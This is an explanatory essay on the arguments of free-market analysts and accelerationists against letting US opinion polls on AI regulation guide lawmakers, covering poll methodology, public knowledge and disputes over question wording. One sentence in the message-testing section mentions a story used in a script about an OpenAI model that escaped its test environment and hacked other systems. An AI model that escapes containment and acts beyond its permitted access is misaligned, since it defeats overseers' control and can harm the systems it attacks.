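# Accelerationist and free-market arguments against letting polls guide AI regulation

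## Who says AI polls should not guide policy, and what are they answering?

Pollsters in the United States regularly find that most adults want the government to regulate artificial intelligence more than it does. Groups that campaign for AI laws cite these results when urging legislators to act. Their opponents, who include free-market policy analysts, technology investors and self-described accelerationists, reply that polls are a poor guide for lawmakers. Some doubt the results, while others accept them but deny that lawmakers should follow them.

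The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, found in spring 2026 that 65% of adults think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). When it asked again that summer, the figure was 68% (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

| | Feb. 17–March 20, 2026 | June 16–July 19, 2026 |
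|---|---|---|
| Adult citizens interviewed | 1,330 | 1,320 |
| "Too little" regulation, everyone | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Independents | 72% or 61% | 61% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| "About the right amount", everyone | 26% | 22% |
| "Too much", everyone | 8% | 8% |

Both spring figures for independents come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Its press release gave 72%, but the full tables it published in August, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give 61% for the same round of interviews. The August tables count people who named no party as independents, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, there were only about 160 independents, so the margin of error is roughly ten points and neither figure is strong evidence of their views.

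The majority held steady over the four months between the two rounds. The three-point rise could be chance, since even among the 1,241 people the centre interviewed both times, the average change (3.4 points) was too small to rule that out. Most heavy AI users also chose "too little" in the summer (63%, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month).

The question is broad, though, and doesn't include a specific rule, agency or cost. Someone who wants chatbots to carry a warning label can give the same answer as someone who wants to ban new models. Much of the later argument is about how far a legislator can rely on such an answer when deciding on a particular bill.

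Other pollsters asked different questions and found that the public leaned the same way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 and found that 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

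### How pollsters get these numbers

For a probability sample, pollsters draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. Annenberg's contractor, the research company SSRS, interviews a panel recruited this way, mostly online. Pew Research Center (2026) used its own such panel for a February survey of 5,119 adults about AI. Other polls use opt-in panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, which is cheaper and faster. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults from several commercial opt-in panels.

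Neither method produces a sample that matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If a sample has too few people without a college degree, each of them counts for more than one person in the final percentages. In the Maryland survey, the weights ran from 0.13 to 2.36, so some respondents' answers counted about eighteen times as much as others'.

The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. It would be about ±2.7 points for a purely random sample of 1,320 people, but unequal weights raise Annenberg's to ±3.5. If there are no other errors, a result of 68% means the true figure is very probably between 64% and 72%. Opt-in panels are not randomly sampled, so their stated margins are valid only if weighting has made the volunteers resemble everyone else.

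That arithmetic doesn't account for how the question is worded. Fox News warns in a note on its own AI poll that wording and question order can influence results. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes survey results on AI as heavily dependent on framing, sampling and timing. AI polls commonly use forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between two stated positions, sometimes with a "not sure" option. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), for example, likely voters chose between mandatory standards for the most advanced AI systems and no regulation at all. 78% chose the standards, 8% chose no regulation and 14% were not sure. Anyone who preferred a third position, such as relying on existing law, would have had to pick one of those answers.

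### How advocates use them

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) both polls on AI and advocates regulation to prevent catastrophic risks, and it is open about the link between the two. In *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, it argued that politicians who want to represent Americans effectively "must act aggressively to regulate AI's next phases of development". The critics dispute this inference from what a majority says in a poll to what legislators must do.

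The subject of that release was SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. Both sides brought polls to that fight. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Popularity of CA SB1047*, from a group that campaigns on AI risk, used one to argue that efforts to discredit the bill had failed with voters. A Chamber of Commerce poll found far less support, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called its question a manipulative push poll, as The American Prospect reported. (Strictly, a push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey. In this dispute people use the phrase as a hostile name for any poll with loaded questions, that is, questions whose wording pushes respondents towards one answer.)

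Since 2025 the main dispute has been over preemption, meaning a federal law that blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. When the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year block of this kind, the children's media group Common Sense Media commissioned a survey. In *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, the group's founder cited the result as one of three reasons to remove the provision. The conservative Institute for Family Studies made the same case to Republicans in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025).

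By 2026 advocacy groups were using polls to put pressure on individual lawmakers. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, surveyed voters in the California district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman working on federal AI legislation, and announced that they opposed his agenda (*TOP-PPP POLL*, 2026). Two weeks later the group used constituent polling again, this time against a preemption bill by Obernolte and his colleague Lori Trahan. In *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), Public Citizen warns that any lawmaker who sides with the industry is on the wrong side of public opinion.

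Annenberg's numbers fit this campaign less well than the headline figure might suggest. When the centre asked in the spring who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and a third were unsure. People can want Washington to lead without wanting it to block the states from regulating, but a majority for more regulation can't be assumed to be a majority against preemption.

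### The critics

People who reject the polls have said rather different things, though they tend to be grouped together. Several of the best-known opponents of AI regulation have said little about polls.

The most direct attack is *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. It accuses Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, of posing false choices in an AI survey and of testing campaign messages under the guise of measuring opinion. *Polling as Propaganda* criticizes only this one poll, and it concedes that public anxieties about AI are real and deserve serious policy attention.

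The libertarian magazine Reason took almost the opposite position in 2023. *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* reported that 61% of adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI could threaten civilisation and that nearly 70% in a YouGov poll backed a six-month pause on some AI development, and it did not dispute either figure. It criticised the fears themselves, arguing that people have reacted to new machines this way for centuries because they can more easily picture the jobs a machine will take over than the new jobs that will follow. Blocking AI, it argued, would block those new jobs too.

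Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is probably the most prolific writer on this side. He is known for advocating permissionless innovation, the principle that new technology should be allowed by default and specific harms dealt with as they appear. He also warns about technopanics, intense reactions to new technology that he considers a poor basis for law. In a statement to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to preempt state rules on the most advanced models. He argued that a patchwork of state laws would burden interstate commerce and weaken the country against China, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge such systems. His argument about expertise concerns officials, not survey respondents. The closest these statements come to the polls is his criticism elsewhere of "fear-based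 regulatory policies". Thierer (2022) keeps a long running list of AI writings, last updated in April 2025, and none of the titles is about polling. It is fair to infer that he would not want a frightened majority to set the rules, but not that he has a critique of how pollsters measure that majority.

In 2024 Dean Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and was sceptical of regulating AI. After complaints about the wording of earlier surveys on SB 1047, he and AIPI's director wrote a new one that set out the arguments on both sides. It still found a majority for the bill. AIPI's announcement does not identify Ball as the source of the complaints, but since he helped to write the new survey, he presumably thinks a good poll is worth having.

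The most vocal investor is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has large stakes in AI companies. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes that he is also a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, so he is well placed to share his view of the polls with the White House. According to a published summary of a podcast interview, *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), he dismissed reports of negative feeling about AI as products of push polls and a hostile press. He appealed instead to revealed preference (what people's use of AI suggests they want, rather than what they tell pollsters), and added that Americans rank AI 29th among political issues. The firm's own notes on the episode, in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI*, confirm his general argument that people's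 use of AI doesn't match the public narrative. They do not mention push polls or the ranking, so those two points rest on the summary alone.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose, mostly online movement which holds that AI and other technology should develop as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to the pseudonymous account "Beff Jezos", run by Guillaume Verdon, and lists Andreessen among the technology figures it attracted. The article names the movement's main adversaries as the field of AI safety and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that worries about AI risk. It does not list pollsters, so the e/acc position on polls mostly has to be inferred. People who think faster is better have no obvious reason to slow down because a majority asks them to. The movement may also matter less than it did. *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist*, a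 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it has faded. Andreessen is the movement's link to the argument about surveys.

### Two claims and three charges

Critics of AI polls make two different claims, and the same speaker often shifts from one to the other. The first is that the polls mismeasure opinion, and that Americans do not really want what the percentages suggest. The second is that public opinion should not decide AI policy, even when polls measure it well. A poll with a fairer question and a better sample could refute the first claim, but no survey could refute the second, because it concerns the role of legislators.

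Doubting the polls and doubting the public's judgment are separate positions. Reason took the polls at face value and thought the public mistaken. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) criticises the polls but defends the use of public opinion. It says that question design varies so much between surveys that results are hard to compare, and that small changes in terminology can produce vastly different answers. It still regards public opinion as a crucial input to democratic policymaking, warns that rules which ignore it risk losing legitimacy, and calls for better polling.

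The critics make three charges, which support different claims. One charge is that advocacy groups word questions to get the answers they want. This supports only the claim that polls mismeasure public opinion. A poll worded that way is weak evidence of what the public thinks, but the public may still want regulation.

The charge that the public is ignorant can support either claim, depending on what the critic means. If respondents have never thought about AI regulation and make up an answer on the spot, the poll records what survey researchers call a non-attitude, and the percentage doesn't measure any opinion that existed before the interview. If they hold a settled view based on films and headlines, the poll has measured it correctly, and the critic's objection is that lawmakers should not act on it.

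The low-salience argument, which Andreessen uses, is that voters care about AI much less than about other issues. It challenges the idea of a mandate, meaning public backing clear and strong enough to justify a particular policy. A legislator can believe that 68% of Americans want more regulation of AI and still doubt that many of them would change their vote over it. The argument therefore doesn't dispute the percentages, and Andreessen could hardly use it if it did, since the ranking he cites also comes from a poll.

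## Do people know enough about AI for their opinions to guide policy?

One argument against letting polls guide AI regulation is that most people know little about AI, so when a pollster asks about it, they either make up an answer or repeat something they have heard. On this view, their answers carry little information about which policies would work, and lawmakers should not rely on them.

Knowing little about AI doesn't automatically make people's opinions a poor guide to policy. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied California's 1988 vote on rival insurance measures and found that people who knew few of the details, but knew where the insurance industry stood, voted much as well-informed people did. Someone who knows little can adopt a sensible opinion from someone who knows more, so a lot depends on where people get their opinions.

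### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Answers to a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business fitted a model in which a small group held a firm view and everyone else answered at random. Christopher Achen reanalysed the data in 1975 and argued that people had real opinions, and that vague questions caused most of the wavering.

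Other researchers tested the idea by asking about a law that did not exist. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked residents whether the "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed, and about a third gave an opinion (*Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, 1980). When The Washington Post repeated the question nationally in 1995, 43% gave an opinion, with 24% wanting to repeal the act and 19% wanting to keep it. More people gave an opinion when told that President Clinton or the Republicans in Congress favoured repeal, and respondents tended to side with their own party. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that offering "no opinion" as an answer cut the share of people giving an opinion on a real but very obscure farm trade bill from about three in ten to about one in ten.

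These experiments show that pollsters can collect opinions from people who have none, but not that such people can produce a large majority. Suppose 78% of respondents favour a rule in a poll that allows only "favour" and "oppose", and a third of all respondents answered by tossing a coin. The coin-tossers added about 17 points to each side. The other two-thirds therefore supplied 61 of a possible 67 points of support, so 92% of them were in favour. Random answers pull a result towards 50%, which makes a lopsided majority look smaller than it is. People split 24 to 19 on the invented law, whereas respondents to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey chose "too little" regulation over "too much" by 65 to 8.

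A critic can explain away a result like that only if uninformed people tend to give the same answer. They might do so because the question's wording favors one answer, because "the government should do more" is easy to say about anything worrying, or because they have all heard the same alarming stories.

The national average barely moved when Annenberg interviewed the same people again in the summer, but it would also stay steady if people switched in opposite directions and canceled each other out. Converse's own test would be more informative here, because it measures the share of individuals who gave the same answer twice.

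### What people know, and what they think "AI" means

Surveys of awareness support the claim that people know little about AI. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of. At least 92% knew each of the older technology giants, but only 74% had heard of OpenAI, 54% of the chipmaker NVIDIA and 47% of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. ChatGPT is better known than its maker, OpenAI. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of adults had heard of it. People can also recognise a company's name without knowing much about it. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-aligned think tank, found that 81% of respondents had not heard enough about Anthropic to form an opinion of it, and in open answers to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), most people knew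 too little to tell the AI companies apart.

The same findings also weaken the second step of the argument. Searchlight's 81% said they had no opinion when asked for one. Alvarez and colleagues included an invented company, Moros, in their list, and only 1.8% of respondents claimed to have heard of it. This test is easier to pass than the Public Affairs Act question, because leaving a box unticked is easier than admitting ignorance to an interviewer, but it suggests that respondents to online polls don't bluff about everything.

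Knowing company names is also different from knowing about regulation. Many people who couldn't name the maker of their blood-pressure pills have a reasonable view on whether someone should test the pills. Questions about what the law already requires of AI developers, or what a proposed rule would cost, would better measure relevant ignorance, but none of these awareness surveys included them.

Respondents may also have different things in mind when they answer the same question. In 2025 Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In October of that year, Second Raven put the same question to 500 adults for *What Do People Really Think About AI?* and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Most had pictured chatbots, while others thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.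 The larger divide was between people who had considered only their own use of AI and the 36% who had considered its effects on society.

| | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 respondents | 50% | 20% |
| Thought only of effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Thought of effects on society | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that the frame determined the answer. The interviews can't establish that, because people gave their reasons after answering, and someone who already disliked AI may have cited job losses to explain why. The replication also reproduced the Ipsos result only loosely, since 20% disagreed, compared with 41% who took the negative side in the Ipsos poll. Still, the pattern looks nothing like random answering. People understood the question differently and answered accordingly, which is closer to Achen's diagnosis than to Converse's.

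A poll showing a majority for "regulating AI" is of limited use to a legislator. That majority may combine people worried about hiring software with people worried about fake videos, and no single bill would satisfy them all.

### Fear as the source of opinion

Adam Thierer offers an explanation of why uninformed people might all lean towards regulation. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) breaks the typical appeal to fear behind a technopanic into a frightening premise, a claim that the danger will arrive unless somebody acts, and a demand for action. In cybersecurity, the premise is that an attack will one day be catastrophic, the claim is that unregulated networks leave everyone exposed, and the demand is for comprehensive regulation. Thierer asks whether evidence supports the premise, whether something else could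 cause the harm, and whether a milder remedy would be enough.

He thinks pessimism wins these debates for reasons unrelated to the size of the danger. Bad news sells, advocates and rival companies gain from alarm, and older people are nostalgic for the world they grew up in. Dime novels, comic books, films and video games all set off panics, and society adapted to each. He cites falling rates of youth murder, robbery and drug use as evidence that the internet had not made things worse.

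In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe news outlets competing in 2023 for the most frightening headline, including a Time cover that read "The End of Humanity". They cite extreme proposals, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from other risks and pushes policymakers towards rules that could stop useful inventions. They concede that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI argue soberly.

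Thierer's remedy is permissionless innovation, which lets people learn from experience and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers must wait until someone has ruled out serious harm. He objects to precaution partly because the benefits it prevents are hard to see. Someone injured by a product can testify, but nobody campaigns for a treatment or tool that a rule kept from being developed. Opinion polls have the same problem because they can measure people's fear of harms they have read about, but not the loss of benefits they never had.

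This is the strongest of the arguments from ignorance, because it would apply even to people who follow the news closely. Its weakness is that a list of panics that faded leaves out the alarms that turned out to be right. In the early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the public outcry, which few people now call a panic, helped to pass a 1962 law that made American drug companies prove their products effective before selling them. Thierer's side can cite the economist Sam Peltzman, who calculated in 1973 that the law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Judging either reading of the episode requires evidence about drugs, beyond the fact that people were frightened.

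Talk of extinction may also not be what moves respondents. In Second Raven's interviews, people who considered society mostly mentioned job losses, followed by privacy and surveillance. They also mentioned misinformation and the concentration of gains in large companies. Respondents to the Slingshot Strategies poll named similar worries. The media may have amplified these worries too, and fear of machines taking jobs is one of the oldest technopanics. But the complaints in the 2024 primer are mainly about other scenarios.

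Not everything the public wants is precautionary. When Anthropic asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the leading answer, at 47%, was to hold AI companies legally liable for harm. Permissionless innovation is also supposed to rely on liability after the fact.

### Using AI and wanting it regulated

Marc Andreessen complains that people panic about AI in polls and then use it every day. Economists often trust revealed preference, meaning what people choose to do, over surveys because people give up money or time when they make a choice but not when they give a pollster an opinion. If people really thought AI was dangerous, the argument goes, they would stop using it.

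AI use is growing. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, though having tried one is far from using one daily. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) gives a higher figure from the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, which found that nearly two-thirds use some form of AI at least weekly.

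Yet public opinion of AI has not improved to match. In the Pew survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one, and Fathom's respondents wanted stronger oversight. The Next Web (2026) quotes the explanation that people "may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it".

People can use AI heavily and still want it regulated. Using a chatbot shows that someone prefers it to going without, under the current rules. It doesn't show whether they would prefer the same product with a safety test behind it, because no individual user can choose that. Drivers want brake standards, and patients who take a daily medicine want a regulator to have checked it. Heavy use gives both groups a reason to care about the rules. Some of the harms people mention also fall on people other than the user, so giving up a chatbot wouldn't prevent them. A translator who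 fears for her job, for example, gains little by refusing to use the software her competitors use.

Usage figures show revealed preference, and they are decent evidence against bans and long pauses, because someone who relies on AI at work would lose something if a law withdrew it, whatever they told a pollster about slowing down. Andreessen also has a point that people can state opinions without giving anything up. Respondents to the Fathom survey were torn over how far regulation should go, and a question that doesn't mention a rule's drawbacks will overstate what people would give up for it.

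### Whether knowing more changes the answer

If ignorance produces the demand for regulation, people who know more should want less of it. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. The experts were much more optimistic than the public. Among experts, 56% thought AI would be good for the country over the next twenty years and 25% were highly worried about job losses, compared with 17% and 56% of the public. But similar shares of both groups, 56% of the experts and about six in ten of the public, worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Another 21% of experts were unsure, according to the chapter *Views of risks, opportunities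 and regulation of AI* (2025), so at most about 23% can have worried more that the government would go too far.

These experts did not share the public's gloom but still leaned towards regulation, which counts against the idea that only frightened people want it. However, the researchers built their list from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of them on policy and ethics, and the results represent only those who replied. The balance of employers in the sample also affects the results, because 60% of the university experts lacked confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. The survey is two years old, and someone who can train a model doesn't necessarily know how a licensing rule would affect a start-up. Nor does the experts' worry about too little regulation show that they trust the government to regulate, since 53% had little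 or no confidence that it would do so effectively.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to supply the missing knowledge in a 2025 survey. It told respondents what AI programs do, including their benefits, and described a proposal to require programs that make important decisions, such as those on loans or medical claims, to pass a test before release. Respondents then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against. Some of the opposing arguments came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, and the Program says experts from each side reviewed the material.

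Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each objection convincing, including 60% for the argument that caution would hurt innovation and lose many possible benefits, which is Thierer's point about unseen costs. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing. In the end, 79% favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. At least four in ten must have found both the first argument for the tests and the first argument against them convincing. A critic could read that as a sign that people agree with whatever they have just read, but it could equally be how fair-minded people react to a good debate.

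The 2025 survey did not ask for opinions before the briefing, so by itself it can't show whether information changed anyone's mind. The programme later asked new samples short questions about several of the same proposals. The questionnaire for *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), used in competitive states and congressional districts, contains no briefing or arguments, and the national survey appears to have used the same questions. *Common Ground 2026* (2026) gives the results.

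| Proposal | Briefed, national, 2025 | Short question, national, 2026 | Short question, range across states and districts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test new AI programs that make important decisions | 79% | 78% | 71–85% |
| Let the government audit such programs already in use | 78% | 74% | 58–77% |
| Label deepfakes | 80% | 86% | 82–91% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% | 77–88% |
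| Seek a treaty against fully autonomous weapons | 74% | 79% | 69–84% |

Briefed and unbriefed people gave similar answers. If the short questions had mostly collected non-attitudes, a detailed briefing and a debate should have shifted the totals more. The comparison is rough, since the samples date from different months and came from opt-in panels, and both surveys offered only "favour" and "oppose", with no "I don't know" option. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) also explains that the programme chose its 2026 questions because earlier briefed surveys had found support in both parties. That selection would have excluded proposals that lose support once people hear the objections.

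Within the briefed sample, support for testing rose with education, from 75% among people with a high-school education or less to 93% among those with a postgraduate degree. Independents, who had heard least about AI, were the least supportive, at 63%. Both patterns are the reverse of what the ignorance argument predicts, though education is a poor stand-in for knowledge of AI and postgraduates are a small part of a sample of 1,202. Random answers might also explain some of the difference by education, because a group with more people answering at random will be closer to 50%. Anthropic found no heavy division by education on most questions in its own survey. The main evidence for the ignorance argument is that heavy AI users in the Annenberg data were slightly less supportive of more regulation, though a clear majority of them still favoured it.

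Leaving AI policy to officials doesn't remove the problem of ignorance. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out, and the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Thierer and his colleagues date the panic over AI to 2023, so the rise could reflect that panic, but it fits just as well with officials learning what the technology could do. When asked whether they felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, 52% said they did not and 30% said they did.

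The survey covered county, city and township officials, most of whom did not expect to make AI decisions soon, so it provides little evidence about members of Congress with expert staff. It also doesn't show that the officials were right to want regulation. Thierer could accept all of its findings, since he already doubts that state officials have the expertise to judge advanced AI. If neither the public nor its representatives know enough, his answer is to let developers experiment and deal with harms as they arise. But that is an argument against anyone writing rules in advance, and its strength doesn't depend on polls.

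## Are the polls worded to produce support for regulation?

Critics say advocacy groups word their AI surveys to get the answers they want. That is easier to check than a claim about what the public knows, because most of the groups publish their questions.

### Who runs the polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has made the critics' case easier to argue. In its press releases, it says that the AI field lacks an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it wants to "pressure lawmakers to take action". A group that hopes to shape opinion has an obvious temptation to word its poll questions in ways that favour support for regulation.

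The AI Policy Institute gets much of its money from a funder who shares its worries about AI. In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, the institute says it received about $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund over the past year, though the two grants it lists total only $1,635,000. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the smaller figure and names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the source. In the same round, the fund recommended $772,000 of Tallinn's money for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which has also commissioned a poll on AI regulation. These funding ties are a good reason to read the poll questions, though they don't make the questions unfair.

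The AI Policy Institute asked voters about the accelerationists themselves in *New Poll*, a November 2023 survey of 1,238 registered voters. Its release describes effective accelerationists as a group who believe in doing "everything possible to speed up AI technology" and think the benefits outweigh the risks. Given that information, 13% of voters had a favourable opinion of them and 65% an unfavourable one.

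This is a roughly accurate one-sentence summary of e/acc, but it leaves out all of the movement's reasons, such as faster medical progress or economic growth, and "everything possible" encourages people to imagine the worst. Few voters can have had a view of e/acc beforehand, so the 65% is mostly a reaction to the description. That makes it weak evidence of the movement's reputation, and even less useful for judging how voters view any particular law.

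### Message testing

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the 2024 primer on the AI technopanic with Thierer and Barkley, made a broader accusation in two articles called "The AI Panic Campaign". She argued that groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory use surveys to find out which descriptions of AI frighten which people, according to *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites. "Dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats. The groups are open about the method. In one study, the Existential Risk Observatory asked participants to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after seeing media items.

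Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he objects to organisations looking for "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a British study in which warnings of extinction largely failed, warnings about warfare and the environment were more effective, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng worries that campaigners will now switch to whichever argument works, and that the resulting laws will harm AI as exaggerated fears harmed nuclear power.

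Both are describing message testing, in which a researcher tries to change people's opinions and measures how much those opinions shift. An ordinary poll is supposed to record what people already think.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is a clear example of wording being revised to build support for regulation. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. The first script in favour of AI safety rules cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and it convinced liberals more than conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious also dropped a line about AI making people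 dumber, because users didn't think it was happening to them.

Testing a script is useful to someone writing a speech, but it reveals little about public opinion, since most Americans have not heard the script and those who do may also hear a reply. Engagious also tested a techno-optimist script, which performed badly, but Engagious itself described that script as full of weak arguments. The first round produced a more useful finding: participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

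Message testing isn't dishonest in itself. AAPOR (2022), the American professional body for pollsters, distinguishes it from push polling and judges it by the same standards as any other poll, including whether it contains false or misleading statements. It becomes misleading when someone reports the answers of people who have just heard a persuasive message as the views of the public.

### ITIF's case against Blue Rose

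ITIF accuses Blue Rose Research of wording its poll questions to produce support for regulation. Blue Rose was looking for messages that help Democrats and is not an AI safety group, so its faults don't automatically count against AIPI. Its slides, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, include the wording of its questions, so readers can check most of ITIF's points.

ITIF begins with a poll question on whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or giving the companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF is right that the wording implies workers and companies can only gain at each other's expense. However, when ITIF quotes the question, it leaves out the best argument for the losing option, that America would outcompete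 the rest of the world.

ITIF's complaint about priming is weaker. It says Blue Rose introduced the idea of an elite using new technology to "stack the deck", then treated 64% agreement as confirmation. On the slides, that phrase appears in Blue Rose's commentary, not in a question. The 64% chose "rigged for the elite" over "mostly fair for everyone", and the question didn't mention AI. ITIF has a better point when it says Blue Rose mixes up AI with the cost of living. Blue Rose claims that voters see the two as one threat, but none of the questions on the slides asks whether they do.

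ITIF also says the report "buries" an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future development, while leading with the 69% who think that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide, along with a third that ITIF doesn't mention. When the question was about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. The slide doesn't explain the 14% missing from those answers, so the comparison is rough, but a small change in the question's subject seems to have shifted the result from a nearly even split to about two pessimists for every optimist.

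ITIF could have made more use of another pair of results. Blue Rose found that 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason. Anyone with the first worry should also have the second, so mentioning AI probably created some of the concern.

ITIF's most serious charge is well founded. Blue Rose's example of a test advertisement opens with a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and the slides give no source for it. Blue Rose was doing message testing, measuring how much such videos raise support for Democrats. Without a source for the projection, this message testing would probably not pass AAPOR's test.

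### Six polls on one California bill

SB 1047 is a better test of the charge because supporters and opponents polled the same bill within three months of each other in 2024.

Supporters of the bill commissioned the first poll. The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, commissioned it in May. For David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 800 likely voters read that companies would have to test the most powerful AI systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid. The description included no costs or objections. Support was 77%, rising to 82% after people read more about the bill's provisions.

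The California Chamber of Commerce's poll came out in August, and *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives its full wording. Respondents first read an estimate that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, in a state that had about 18 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" liable for fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that some people thought it would drive companies away. The question did not mention safety. 28% of respondents supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

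The Chamber told The American Prospect that its wording came directly from the bill. But the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which excludes almost any company people would call a small start-up. Rosenblatt also reports that voters "express great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation, but they had just read about that concern in the question. Both sides asked loaded questions, but the Chamber's poll misdescribed the bill, which is a worse fault than leaving out the objections to it.

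The AI Policy Institute's own polls were fairer than either. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024) had respondents read arguments from both sides before answering, though one of the opponents' arguments was that supporters were "fear mongering", which is closer to an insult than an argument. The survey found 59% in support of the bill and 20% opposed.

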